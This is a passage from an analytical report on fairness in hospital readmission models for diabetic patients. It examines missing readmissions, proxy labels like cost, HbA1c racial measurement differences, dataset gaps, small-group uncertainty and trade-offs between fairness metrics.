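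Estimates vary widely of how many returns to hospital are missed when observation stays are not counted. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, report that Medicare's penalty programme misses nearly one in five repeat hospital stays because the first stay, the second or both were for observation. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (2022) found that observation made up less than 3 per cent of repeat stays. At a Milwaukee hospital network, Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, counted 8,456 readmissions, 876 observation stays and 2,301 emergency visits within 30 days of discharge. Observation stays therefore made up about 9 per cent of the returns that led to a stay.

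The effect on racial comparisons is easier to bound. If the difference that Wright and colleagues found turned 3.9 per cent of Black patients' readmissions into observation stays, a true readmission rate of 12.2 per cent would appear as 11.7 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because they compared only stays of up to two days and many readmissions last longer.

Readmissions to other hospitals are a bigger gap in the data. *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination* (2023) found that 31.6 per cent of older adults' readmissions were to a different hospital. Its breakdown by race implies a share of 35 to 37 per cent for Black patients and about 31 per cent for white patients. The share was slightly higher for men than for women, and patients who were readmitted to a different hospital were up to a year younger on average.

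If 12 per cent of patients in each racial group were actually readmitted, a single hospital's records would show about 8.3 per cent for white patients and 7.7 per cent for Black patients. That difference is almost as large as the one Strack and colleagues found in the Diabetes 130 data, where the rates were 9.5 and 8.8 per cent. Diabetes 130 should miss fewer readmissions because it includes those within the same hospital network, but missing readmissions may still help explain why white patients have the higher rate there, while Black patients have the higher rate in insurance claims, which follow patients between hospitals.

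Missing readmissions can also distort comparisons between hospitals. *Private-Sector Readmissions for Inpatient Surgery in Veterans Health Administration Hospitals* (2024) split 104 veterans' hospitals into two halves by how many of their surgical patients' readmissions were to hospitals outside the veterans' system. When only readmissions within the system were counted, the rate was 9.7 per cent in the half with more outside readmissions and 11.6 per cent in the other. With all readmissions included, the rates were 13.5 and 13.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

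### What missing returns do to error rates

Suppose 120 of 1,000 patients return. A model flags 60 of them and 200 of the others. Now suppose the records lose a quarter of the returns, whether or not the model flagged them:

| | All returns known | A quarter missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 12% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 22.7% | 23.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 23.1% | 17.3% |

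The false negative rate stays the same and the false positive rate hardly changes, but the positive predictive value falls by a quarter. The model's warnings therefore look less useful for the group with more readmissions missing from the records. A model trained on these records would also underestimate readmission risk by a quarter.

Losses are unlikely to be this even. If the missing patients are mostly people with few earlier visits, the model will have flagged few of them. The audit then counts the model's misses as correct predictions, so the measured false negative rate is too low.

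### Overuse and deferred care

In Maryland and Florida, readmission tools missed more white patients' returns and raised more false alarms about Black patients. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because white and better-off patients overuse care, so some make unplanned returns even though their risk is low. Black and poorer patients may put off care, so some who are ill enough to return never do. A model would then miss the returns of the low-risk patients and appear to raise false alarms about the ill patients who didn't return.

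Wang and colleagues did not directly test whether overuse or deferred care was the main cause of the differences in prediction. They had no measure of unmet need, and their records lacked laboratory results, medicines and doctors' notes. Their published rates allow an indirect test. If overuse were the main cause, white patients whom LACE did not flag should return to hospital more often than unflagged Black patients, but they returned slightly less often in both Maryland and Florida. If deferred care were the main cause, a smaller share of flagged Black patients than of flagged white patients should have a recorded return, but the share was about the same in Maryland and higher in Florida.

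Deferred care would also have to be extremely common to account for the false alarms. Of every 1,000 Black patients discharged in Maryland, LACE flagged 186, and 47 of those returned. The false positive rate would fall to white patients' 11 per cent only if another 48 flagged patients had needed readmission but stayed away, meaning that half of the flagged patients who needed to come back did not. Some patients surely put off care, but half is a lot to assume.

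There is little independent evidence of overuse in unplanned hospital care, where it matters most. *Does Low‐Value Care Explain Health Care Utilization Inequities* (2025) found that 31 per cent of white patients with an acute respiratory infection received antibiotics, which rarely help, compared with 16 to 18 per cent in four Asian groups, but unnecessary prescriptions are very different from unplanned hospital stays. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (2024) describes racial differences in low-value care in acute settings as poorly understood. There is more evidence for deferred care. Kressin and Lin (2015), in *Race/ethnicity, and Americans' perceptions and experiences of over- and under-use of care*, note that most documented racial disparities involve too little necessary care. McDaniel and Chou's finding that Black patients in Alabama returned less often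 than expected from their illnesses is also consistent with deferred care, though it has other explanations.

Different readmission rates explain part of the pattern, since a single cut-off flags more people in a higher-risk group. But Black patients in Maryland were readmitted only 15 per cent more often than white patients, while LACE flagged them 44 per cent more often.

Differences in illness better explain the extra flags. Black patients in Maryland had a 19 per cent higher average score on the Charlson index of serious illness and stayed in hospital half a day longer, and LACE gives points for both. Flagged patients in the two groups returned at about the same rate, so the extra flags seem to have gone mostly to people who were at higher risk. This difference in risk would produce the gaps in both error rates even if the groups used care in the same way.

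Wang and colleagues also suggest that teaching hospitals, which treat more Black patients, may prevent readmissions that would otherwise have happened, as a model predicted. In Maryland, major teaching hospitals accounted for 19.3 per cent of Black patients' discharges and 17.6 per cent of white patients'. A difference of less than two points can't explain a five-point gap in false positives. The difference was larger in Florida, at 16.0 per cent for Black patients and 10.2 per cent for white patients. But Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues found that diabetic patients treated at academic hospitals had more readmissions than expected, whereas better follow-up should lead to fewer.

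### How a hospital's habits become a patient's record

Black and white Americans often use different hospitals. In Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues' study, 48 per cent of Black patients' admissions were to hospitals with at least 400 beds, compared with 35 per cent of white patients'. Hospitals also differ in how readily they admit people and how thoroughly they record illnesses. A model has only the resulting records, so differences in hospital practice appear in its predictions as differences between patients.

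One hospital might admit a man with chest pain for a night of monitoring, while another might keep him under observation without admitting him. If he is in hospital again six months later, his record will show one earlier admission in the first case and none in the second. In Ebrahim's model, the earlier admission raises his predicted odds of readmission by 46 per cent, even though the condition of his heart is the same in both cases.

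Hospitals' patterns of care can affect predictions differently by race because Black and white patients tend to use different hospitals. Wright and colleagues found that the proportion of Black patients was more than twice as high at hospitals with below-average use of both observation and short admissions as at hospitals with above-average use of both. Patients at the low-use hospitals have fewer chances to build up a record of earlier stays, so a model trained on all the hospitals together may underestimate their risk. Pooling hospitals also hides differences in treatment within them. Black patients were 3.9 percentage points more likely than white patients at the same hospital to be under observation, but only half a point more likely nationally, because they more often used hospitals where observation was rare.

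Billing habits may explain some of Wright and colleagues' results. In their model, the share of stays classified as observation rises by about 40 percentage points between 2007 and 2008, which looks more like a change in coding or data collection than in medical practice. They adjusted for year, so this may not affect the racial comparison much.

Diagnosis codes have a similar problem. In Wang and colleagues' data, white patients averaged 15.5 recorded diagnoses in Maryland and 13.3 in Florida, while Black patients averaged 14.6 and 11.7. Charlson scores were nearly the same in the two states and Florida had the higher readmission rate, so Maryland's hospitals probably recorded more of what they found. Within each state, Black patients had fewer diagnoses than white patients but higher Charlson scores, so a model that counts diagnoses could rate Black patients as healthier when they were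 sicker.

Admission rates also vary between doctors in the same hospital. Khidir and colleagues estimated that a doctor at the 10th percentile admitted 22 per cent of emergency patients and one at the 90th percentile 48 per cent, a range more than four times the gap between Black and white patients. Doctors who admitted more white patients also admitted more Black patients, with a correlation of 0.98, so a few biased doctors are unlikely to have caused the racial gap. A bias shared by all doctors would produce the same correlation, but Khidir and colleagues think structural causes are more likely. The outcome that a readmission model tries to predict for a borderline patient therefore depends partly on which doctor was on duty.

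### When cost stood in for illness

The best-documented case of a misleading outcome comes from a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained its 2013–2015 scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Health systems treated this prediction as a measure of need, and patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care.

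The algorithm predicted costs as intended. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found from diagnoses and laboratory results that Black patients were much sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes was also worse, with HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher.

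The algorithm went wrong because it used cost to measure illness, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore underestimated how sick they were.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the harm by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase is an upper limit on what a better algorithm could achieve, because the estimate used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict.

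They then trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model was somewhat worse at forecasting spending, since the patients it selected accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, moving away from cost as the only outcome reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

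Doctors made the final decision on most patients but did little to correct the original error. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

A readmission label has the same weakness, because it also records the care a patient received. A model could predict recorded readmissions perfectly for two groups of patients and still underestimate the needs of the group with more hospital returns missing from the data.

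But the error is probably smaller for readmission than for cost. Total cost includes a lot of planned and specialist care, which unequal access can affect most. Readmissions are mostly emergencies, and Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' data had more emergency visits and admissions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays as a better outcome to predict than total cost. Preventing readmissions is also a hospital's actual goal, whereas cost was only a substitute for health.

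The direction of the error is also less certain. Poor access to clinics can cause extra readmissions, poor access to hospitals can prevent needed ones, and one group may face both. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the error in the cost label because they had measures of illness that did not depend on spending. The equivalent test for readmission would compare HbA1c and kidney function in Black and white diabetic patients with the same readmission score.

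## Which patients do the records describe poorly?

Hospital records are least informative about diabetic patients who belong to small racial groups, have no recorded race, are under about 40, or die soon after going home. HbA1c, the blood test that reflects average sugar over two to three months, also runs higher in Black patients than in white patients with the same blood sugar. This difference could barely change a group's average readmission score, because fewer than one in five patients in the Diabetes 130 data had an HbA1c result and the result only weakly predicts readmission.

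### What a missing HbA1c means

Strack and colleagues found an HbA1c result for 18.4 per cent of their patients. They also accepted results from the three months before admission, but these made up only 0.1 per cent of cases.

| HbA1c | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 57,080 | 9.4% |
| Below 8% | 6,637 | 8.9% |
| Above 8%, diabetes medicines changed | 4,071 | 8.9% |
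| Above 8%, medicines unchanged | 2,196 | 7.6% |

Strack and colleagues took an HbA1c test as a sign that staff were paying attention to a patient's diabetes. They concluded that patients admitted mainly for diabetes were readmitted less often if their HbA1c was measured, whatever the result. Their regression supports this only for high results. Compared with untested patients, the odds of readmission were 33 per cent lower after a high result with a change of medicine and 44 per cent lower after a high result without one. After a result below 8 per cent, the odds were the same as for untested patients.

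Other work has also found that patients with high blood sugar return to hospital less often. *Trajectories, bifurcations, and pseudo-time in large clinical datasets* reanalysed the Diabetes 130 data and called the pattern paradoxical. In *Association between glycosylated haemoglobin and outcomes for patients discharged from hospital*, the 52 patients who returned within 30 days had an average HbA1c of about 8.2 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for the others. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that a very high result often points to a problem that staff can fix, while a lower one is more common in frail patients with kidney disease or anaemia.

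Whether a patient gets an HbA1c test depends on the hospital's testing practices. *Diabetes Detection and Communication among Patients Admitted through the Emergency Department* found HbA1c results for 15.6 per cent of diabetic inpatients at one public hospital, though 97.5 per cent had an ordinary glucose reading. *Using Automated HbA1c Testing to Detect Diabetes Mellitus in Orthopedic Inpatients* describes an Australian hospital whose software ordered the test for every emergency patient aged 54 or over with no result in the past three months. In that hospital's records, a missing result for a 60-year-old probably means the patient was tested recently, while for a 40-year-old it may mean that nobody thought to order a test. *Psychosocial and Demographic Factors That Influence HbA1c Testing Frequency in Diabetics* found that testing outside hospital in the US varied with insurance, sex and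 ethnicity.

The public file records HbA1c as none (not tested), normal, above 7 or above 8. If a researcher keeps "none" as its own category, the model's weight for it reflects the decision to test and carries little information about the patient's blood sugar. Numbering the values from 0 to 3 is worse, because it ranks untested patients below those with normal blood sugar. Deleting untested patients removes four fifths of the data.

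The first option can give different scores to two groups with the same blood sugar if doctors test one group less often. The effect should be small here. If 10 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of another had a test result, their average predicted risk would differ by about 0.1 percentage points, based on the crude rates above.

Newer records should have fewer missing HbA1c results, because the American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024) recommends the test for every admitted patient with diabetes who has no result from the previous three months. NEJM Clinician's summary of the 2026 edition lists HbA1c measurement too. A hospital can also find more results by searching further back. Among the surgical patients in *Robust Causal Inference for EHR-based Studies of Point Exposures* (2025), 66 to 73 per cent had no HbA1c result in the month before their operation,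 but only 4 to 7 per cent had none in the preceding year. A hospital that tests nearly everyone therefore shouldn't reuse the weight a model learned for "not measured" from 1999–2008 records.

### The same blood sugar, a different HbA1c

HbA1c measures how much sugar is attached to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. It is an indirect measure of blood sugar, and anything that shortens the life of red cells lowers the HbA1c reading.

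In *Relationship Between Average Glucose Levels and HbA1c Differs Across Racial Groups*, Nathan, Herman and colleagues (2024) had 1,454 people with type 2 diabetes wear glucose sensors for ten days, then measured their HbA1c. At the same average glucose, Black patients' HbA1c was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than white patients'. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index.

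Bergenstal, Gal and colleagues (2017) followed 104 Black and 104 white patients with type 1 diabetes for twelve weeks. In *Racial differences in the relationship of glucose concentrations and hemoglobin A1c levels*, they report that Black patients' HbA1c was 0.8 percentage points higher overall and 0.4 points higher at the same average glucose, so about half of the overall gap reflected higher glucose.

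The two research groups disagree about the cause. Bergenstal and colleagues found no significant racial difference in glycated albumin, a similar measure based on a blood protein outside the red cells, and suspected that the cause was specific to haemoglobin. Nathan and colleagues found a difference in glycated albumin as well, which counts against that explanation. Their study was much larger, and Bergenstal and colleagues may have had too few patients to detect the difference.

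Two inherited conditions instead lower HbA1c. One is sickle cell trait, in which people carry one copy of the sickle cell gene and usually have no symptoms. Lacy, Wellenius and colleagues, in *Association of sickle cell trait with hemoglobin A1c in African Americans*, found that the trait lowered HbA1c by 0.29 points at the same fasting glucose. Of their 4,620 participants, 7.9 per cent had the trait. One study in the review *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States* found no such effect. Even if the trait does lower HbA1c, it can't explain why Black patients' results are higher on average.

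The other condition is G6PD deficiency, the lack of an enzyme that protects red cells. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the deficiency is more common in men. Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, found that about 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men in the UK carry a variant that causes it. Male carriers' HbA1c was 0.9 points lower than other men's, although their glucose was almost the same. Fewer than 1 in 50 of these carriers had been diagnosed with the deficiency.

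These errors can be serious when HbA1c has a large weight in a prediction. Martin and colleagues used a standard British calculator to predict the ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes for two hypothetical 40-year-old Black men with identical risk factors. Without HbA1c, both scored 48.6 per cent. The score fell to 30 per cent for the man given the average HbA1c of male carriers of the variant, and rose to 71 per cent for the man given the average of male non-carriers.

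Readmission models give HbA1c much less weight than that. In the Diabetes 130 file, the measurement difference matters only if it pushes a patient over the 7 or 8 per cent threshold. If it wrongly pushed one in ten tested Black patients over 8 per cent, that would affect less than 2 per cent of all Black patients. In Strack and colleagues' regression, crossing that threshold changes predicted risk by less than four percentage points for a typical patient admitted mainly for diabetes or circulatory disease, so Black patients' average score would move by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The direction also varies, since a high result lowers the predicted risk of patients admitted for diabetes and tends to raise it for those with circulatory disease.

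Inaccurate HbA1c results could matter more at diagnosis and after discharge than in the readmission prediction itself. Men who carry the G6PD variants were diagnosed with type 2 diabetes 4.1 years later than other men (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 7.7), and a model for diabetic patients leaves out men who are still undiagnosed. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, a study of African immigrants in the US, found that the test missed every case of abnormal blood sugar among people with G6PD deficiency. After discharge, Massachusetts General Hospital warns, treating everyone to the same HbA1c target could expose Black patients to more episodes of low blood sugar, which might lead to some of them being readmitted.

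The difference also complicates any audit that uses HbA1c as an independent measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients' HbA1c was 0.6 points higher than white patients' at the same algorithm score. By Nathan and colleagues' figures, the test could account for between a third and all of that gap. Obermeyer and colleagues' main finding is based on the number of chronic illnesses and doesn't depend on the HbA1c gap.

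### Missing and coarse fields

Weight is missing for 97 per cent of encounters in the Diabetes 130 file, because US hospitals did not have to record it in a structured form before a 2009 law. The payer (whoever covers the bill) is missing for 40 per cent according to Strack and colleagues' text and 52 per cent according to their table. Strack and colleagues dropped both fields, as did Nakatani and Hashimoto.

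Strack and colleagues considered the payer irrelevant to readmission. That looks doubtful, because the readmission gap between Medicaid and privately insured patients in Alabama was about fifteen times the gap between Black and white patients. The payer is also the only direct sign of a patient's finances in the file, which has no field for income or housing. Without the payer field, a model can detect poverty only through its effects, such as emergency visits.

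The race field has few missing values. However, R Documentation's *Hospital Readmission Data for Patients with Diabetes*, which describes a public copy of the data, notes that the source doesn't explain how hospitals collected race, so the category recorded may be a patient's own choice or a clerk's guess.

Poor documentation of this kind is common in fairness research. Fabris and colleagues point out that many researchers have tested for sex bias in German Credit, a popular dataset of loan records, although sex can't be reliably recovered from it. Researchers have also misread Diabetes 130. Patro and colleagues describe every patient in it as having received a diabetes drug during the stay, but Strack and colleagues required only that patients receive some medication.

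"Other" is a poor category because Strack and colleagues merged Hispanic and Asian patients into it. In their regression, patients in this group had 23 per cent lower odds of readmission than African American patients if they were discharged home, but 28 per cent higher odds if they were discharged anywhere else, such as to a nursing facility. These differences aren't visible in the group's unremarkable crude readmission rate of 8.2 per cent, and it is impossible to tell from the merged category whether they apply to Hispanic patients, Asian patients or others in the group.

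Unknown race can be a much bigger problem in other hospitals' records. *The potential for utilising in‐hospital glucose measurements* covers 81,763 people admitted to hospital in Oxford. Ethnicity was unstated for 23.1 per cent of them, while 3.1 per cent were recorded as Asian and 1.1 per cent as Black. If one in twenty of the patients with unstated ethnicity were Black, the true number of Black patients would be about double the recorded number.

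Missing social information can be harder to spot. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026), 13 to 66 per cent of the values for each social factor were missing for young people with type 2 diabetes, and the researchers counted a missing value as the absence of a problem. Under that rule, if nobody asked about housing, a homeless child is treated the same as a child with secure housing.

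The records group age into ten-year bands, so a model can't distinguish a patient aged 71 from one aged 79. Fairlearn's *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset*, a version made for teaching fairness methods, reduces these bands to three: 30 or younger, 30 to 60, and over 60. Two thirds of the patients are over 60, and an audit that uses this version can't detect any difference between those aged 65 and those aged 85.

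Researchers often deal with missing values by deleting incomplete rows, which can change the mix of patients in the data. Suppose a hospital has 800 white and 200 Black patients, and the payer is missing for 30 per cent of the white patients and 60 per cent of the Black patients. Deleting those rows leaves 560 white and 80 Black patients, so the Black share falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent. If 12 per cent of Black patients are readmitted, the data will include about 10 of their readmissions instead of 24.

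Patients whose records list a payer may also differ from those whose records were deleted. If clerks most often fail to record the payer during emergency admissions, deletion removes the sickest patients and lowers the apparent readmission rate, especially for Black patients. If one hospital in a group never records the payer, deletion removes that whole hospital. For fields with fewer missing values, Nakatani and Hashimoto avoided deleting records by keeping "unknown" as a category. Weighting the complete records is another remedy.

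### Twelve readmissions

Suppose a test set holds 12 readmitted Asian patients and the model misses 4 of them. The false negative rate is 33 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 14 to 61 per cent. It comes from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 4/12, the share of Asian patients' returns that the model missed, n is the 12 returns, and z is 1.96. If the model misses 40 per cent of white patients' returns, it could be serving Asian patients much better or much worse than white patients. One more miss would raise the miss rate for Asian patients from 33 to 42 per cent.

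Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would require about 340 readmitted Asian patients in the test set. Asian patients account for about 0.63 per cent of the encounters in Diabetes 130, so at the file's overall readmission rate, the test set would need about 480,000 encounters to include that many. That is nearly five times as many encounters as the whole file contains.

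A single hospital has even less data on small groups. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) lists intensive care units with more than 2,000 recorded stays each. One had 61 Asian patients among 4,320 stays, and another had 3 Asian patients and 42 Black patients among 2,529. If a tenth of those Black patients returned within 30 days, the second unit's audit of Black patients would include only about four who were readmitted.

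Claims that a model is fair need as much scrutiny as claims that it is biased. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* did not correct its model because no gap in false negative rates between groups reached 10 percentage points. That threshold is reasonable for a dataset this large, since even the Asian group had roughly 350 readmissions, which gives a margin of error of about five points.

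With 12 readmissions, the rule would be close to useless. A model with a true miss rate of 38 per cent in every group would fail it by chance more than half the time, while a model that misses 58 per cent of the small group's readmissions would pass about one time in six. Zhang and Chu were right to leave Asian patients, who had only 13 readmissions, out of their error rates.

Dividing patients by race, sex and age together leaves even fewer in each group. In a test set of 20,000 encounters from Diabetes 130, about 400 would involve Hispanic patients. If their sex and age mix matched everyone else's, about 140 of those encounters would involve women over 60, and about 16 of the 140 would end in readmission. A model that missed 6 of the 16 readmissions would have a false negative rate of 38 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 18 to 61 per cent.

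Looking at one attribute at a time can hide differences between subgroups. If a model missed 60 per cent of readmissions among older Hispanic women and 20 per cent among older Hispanic men, and the two groups had equal numbers of readmissions, the rate for older Hispanic patients would be 40 per cent, which might look ordinary. Merging small groups narrows the interval around the estimate, but the result may not describe any of those groups well, as the "other" category shows.

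A few wrong entries can also distort an audit's results. Ebrahim simulated miscoded counts in a hospital cohort based on the Diabetes 130 data. About twelve miscoded counts among 35,000 patients made a common calibration test reject a correct model 45 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. In a group of 140 patients, one or two such errors could affect the result.

### Younger patients

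Only 1,808 of Strack and colleagues' 69,984 patients were 30 or younger, and 112 of those were readmitted within 30 days. A test set with 30 per cent of the data would include about 34 of these readmissions. An estimated false negative rate of 50 per cent would then have a confidence interval from 34 to 66 per cent.

Strack and colleagues' regression shows how unstable results can become with so few patients. Among patients admitted by a cardiologist, the odds of readmission were six times as high for those under 30 as for those aged 30 to 60, but among patients admitted by a general practitioner, they were about half as high. Few people under 30 have a cardiologist, so the sixfold difference probably comes from a handful of patients.

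Keeping only each patient's first encounter can make younger patients' readmission risk look lower than it is. In Strack and colleagues' data, the readmission rate was 6.2 per cent for patients aged 30 or younger, 7.4 per cent for those aged 30 to 60 and 10.2 per cent for those over 60. In Zhang and Chu's data, which kept repeat encounters, patients under 40 had a rate of 12.4 per cent, slightly above the 11.9 per cent for those aged 60 to 79. The difference in age bands is probably too small to explain the reversal. More likely, a small number of young people are readmitted repeatedly, as happens with ketoacidosis, and the first-encounter rule removes most of their returns. A model trained on first encounters would associate youth with low risk and so underestimate these patients' risk when a hospital scored every discharge.

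The predictors may also work better for older patients. A hypothetical 24-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes runs out of insulin and spends two days in hospital with ketoacidosis. She has few diagnoses, takes one medicine and has never been admitted before, so a model that counts illnesses, medicines and earlier stays will give her a low risk score. She may be readmitted because she has an eating disorder, can't afford insulin or has no regular doctor, and the Diabetes 130 file has no field for the last two.

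The way researchers group diagnoses can make this worse. Strack and colleagues put every diabetes code into one category, so a young woman with ketoacidosis and a 70-year-old with a diabetic foot ulcer can have the same main diagnosis.

These factors make it plausible that models miss more readmissions among younger patients, but no study has shown that they cause the age gaps in published audits. The main audit's gap comes partly from its unusual data. The Boston model had almost equal false negative rates across age bands, but its youngest band covered ages 18 to 50 and could hide a problem among patients in their twenties. Comparing false negative rates for type 1 and type 2 diabetes within the same age band would show whether diabetes type matters more than age.

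### Older patients and the competing risk of death

A patient who dies at home ten days after discharge can't be readmitted. Statisticians call such a death a competing risk because it prevents the event they want to count. The Diabetes 130 file marks deaths in hospital and discharges to a hospice, but its "No" label for readmission covers both a patient who recovered and one who died at home.

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients aged 65 and 1,000 aged 85, none of them to a hospice:

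| Within 30 days | Aged 65 | Aged 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to hospital | 110 | 110 |
| Died without returning | 10 | 70 |
| Neither | 880 | 820 |
| Readmission rate, deaths counted as "No" | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Readmission rate, deaths excluded | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Returned or died | 12.0% | 18.0% |

The usual label makes the two groups look equally healthy, although the older patients were 50 per cent more likely to return or die. A model trained on that label would learn to give low scores to patients who resemble the 70 who died. If it flagged 40 of those 70, an audit would count all 40 as false alarms. If it also flagged 200 of the 820 patients who did well, the audit would report a false positive rate of 27 per cent, compared with 24 per cent if the patients who died were left out.

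Excluding the deaths gives the readmission rate among survivors, 11.8 per cent. This equals the rate without any deaths only if the patients who died would otherwise have returned as often as the survivors, but they were probably sicker. If half of the 70 would have returned, the rate without deaths would be 14.5 per cent.

The timing of a death also determines whether researchers should exclude the patient. Staff know at discharge who has died in hospital or is going to a hospice, so excluding those patients matches how a hospital would use the model. But staff don't know who will die at home the following week, so excluding those patients makes the test population differ from the one the hospital must score.

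Strack and colleagues excluded about 1,500 patients who died in hospital or were discharged to a hospice. Counting them as "not readmitted" would have lowered the overall readmission rate from 9.2 to 9.0 per cent. Even if all of them were over 60, the rate for that age group would have fallen only from 10.2 to 9.9 per cent. Including them could have a larger effect on accuracy. If the discharge code is one of the predictors, a model can learn that dead patients never return. The resulting correct predictions, mostly for older people, would raise its measured accuracy without helping any patient.

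Age is also linked to where patients go after hospital. In Strack and colleagues' data, 7.2 per cent of patients who went home were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 12.8 per cent of those who went elsewhere. When Strack and colleagues removed discharge destination from their regression, the estimated effect of age changed by 49 per cent. A model without that field may therefore attribute to age some of the risk associated with discharge to nursing homes and other care facilities.

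The main audit left out every encounter labelled "No", so mislabelled deaths can't explain why its preferred model missed so many early returns among patients over 80. If anything, deaths should have made early returns a larger share of the oldest group's remaining encounters, because some patients who would have returned later died first. But the audit's figures imply that early returns made up a smaller share in this group than among patients aged 60 to 79.

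Researchers who can link hospital records to death records could predict whether a patient will be readmitted or die, instead of readmission alone. This would stop a death at home from counting as a success, but it would also count an expected death as a failure of care, even when the patient had chosen to stay at home.

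## Can the disparities be reduced without creating others?

The disparities can be only partly reduced without creating others. When groups return to hospital at different rates, closing one gap leaves another open, and some corrections lower the scores of the group at higher risk. The most careful test on the Diabetes 130 data narrowed the racial gap in flagging rates, but probably mainly by flagging fewer patients. The most encouraging results come from a different task, predicting which emergency patients doctors will admit, where researchers improved predictions for small groups with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

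### The arithmetic limit

A group's false positive rate follows from its base rate (p), its positive predictive value (PPV) and its false negative rate (FNR):

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published this identity in 2017. It holds for any model because it is derived only from counts of patients. Suppose that a model has a PPV of 30 per cent and a false negative rate of 60 per cent in both groups, and that the base rates are those from the national claims study, 10.2 per cent for white patients and 12.2 per cent for Black patients.

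| Per 1,000 patients | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 102 | 122 |
| Returned and flagged | 41 | 49 |
| All flagged | 136 | 163 |
| Flagged but did not return | 95 | 114 |
| Did not return | 898 | 878 |
| False positive rate | 10.6% | 13.0% |

No algorithm can remove the 2.4-point gap while keeping the other two rates equal. The hospital could equalise both error rates instead, but then a flag would no longer mean the same risk in each group. Of the flagged patients, 34 per cent of Black patients would return, compared with 30 per cent of white patients.

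Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. As Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, false negative rates, false positive rates and calibration can't all be equal across groups when the outcome is more common in one of them. The exception is a model that predicts perfectly, and no readmission model does.

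A gap of 2.4 points in false positive rates matters little if flagged patients get a phone call. Nurses would make 24 extra calls for every 1,000 Black patients who would not have been readmitted, which would take some of their time. The gap matters more if a flag delays discharge, and it grows if base rates are further apart. With base rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the same assumptions give false positive rates of 10.4 and 23.3 per cent. In Zhang and Chu's Diabetes 130 test data, African American and Caucasian patients were readmitted at almost the same rate, so the difference would force a gap of only about 0.4 points.

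In Maryland, LACE's false positive rate was five points higher for Black patients than for white patients, a larger gap than their different readmission rates can justify. If LACE had missed the same share of readmissions in both groups and its flags had been equally reliable, those rates would have produced a gap of only about two points.

Despite this limit, updating an out-of-date model can make it both fairer and more accurate. When Wang and colleagues retrained the Medicare measure on Maryland data, its racial gap in false negatives halved and its AUROC rose. The retrained version also had the smallest gaps by income of any tool they tested in that state, on all four of their measures.

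### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing changes how much each patient counts during training. It gives each combination of group and outcome this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of patients who would have that combination of race and readmission outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Suppose a hospital has 800 white patients, of whom 82 are readmitted, and 200 Black patients, of whom 24 are readmitted.

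| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, readmitted | 82 | 1.03 | 84.8 |
| White, not readmitted | 718 | 1.00 | 715.2 |
| Black, readmitted | 24 | 0.88 | 21.2 |
| Black, not readmitted | 176 | 1.02 | 178.8 |

The real readmission rates are 10.25 per cent for white patients and 12 per cent for Black patients. Weighting discounts Black patients' readmissions and makes both rates appear to be 10.6 per cent. A model that fits the weighted data well will therefore underestimate Black patients' risk by an average of 1.4 percentage points. If the threshold for flagging patients is 11 per cent, the model could easily miss a Black patient whose real risk is 12 per cent.

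The evidence suggests that a single hospital's records miss a larger share of Black patients' readmissions. If so, reweighing would add to the underestimate of their readmissions. It would make sense if the records overcounted them instead.

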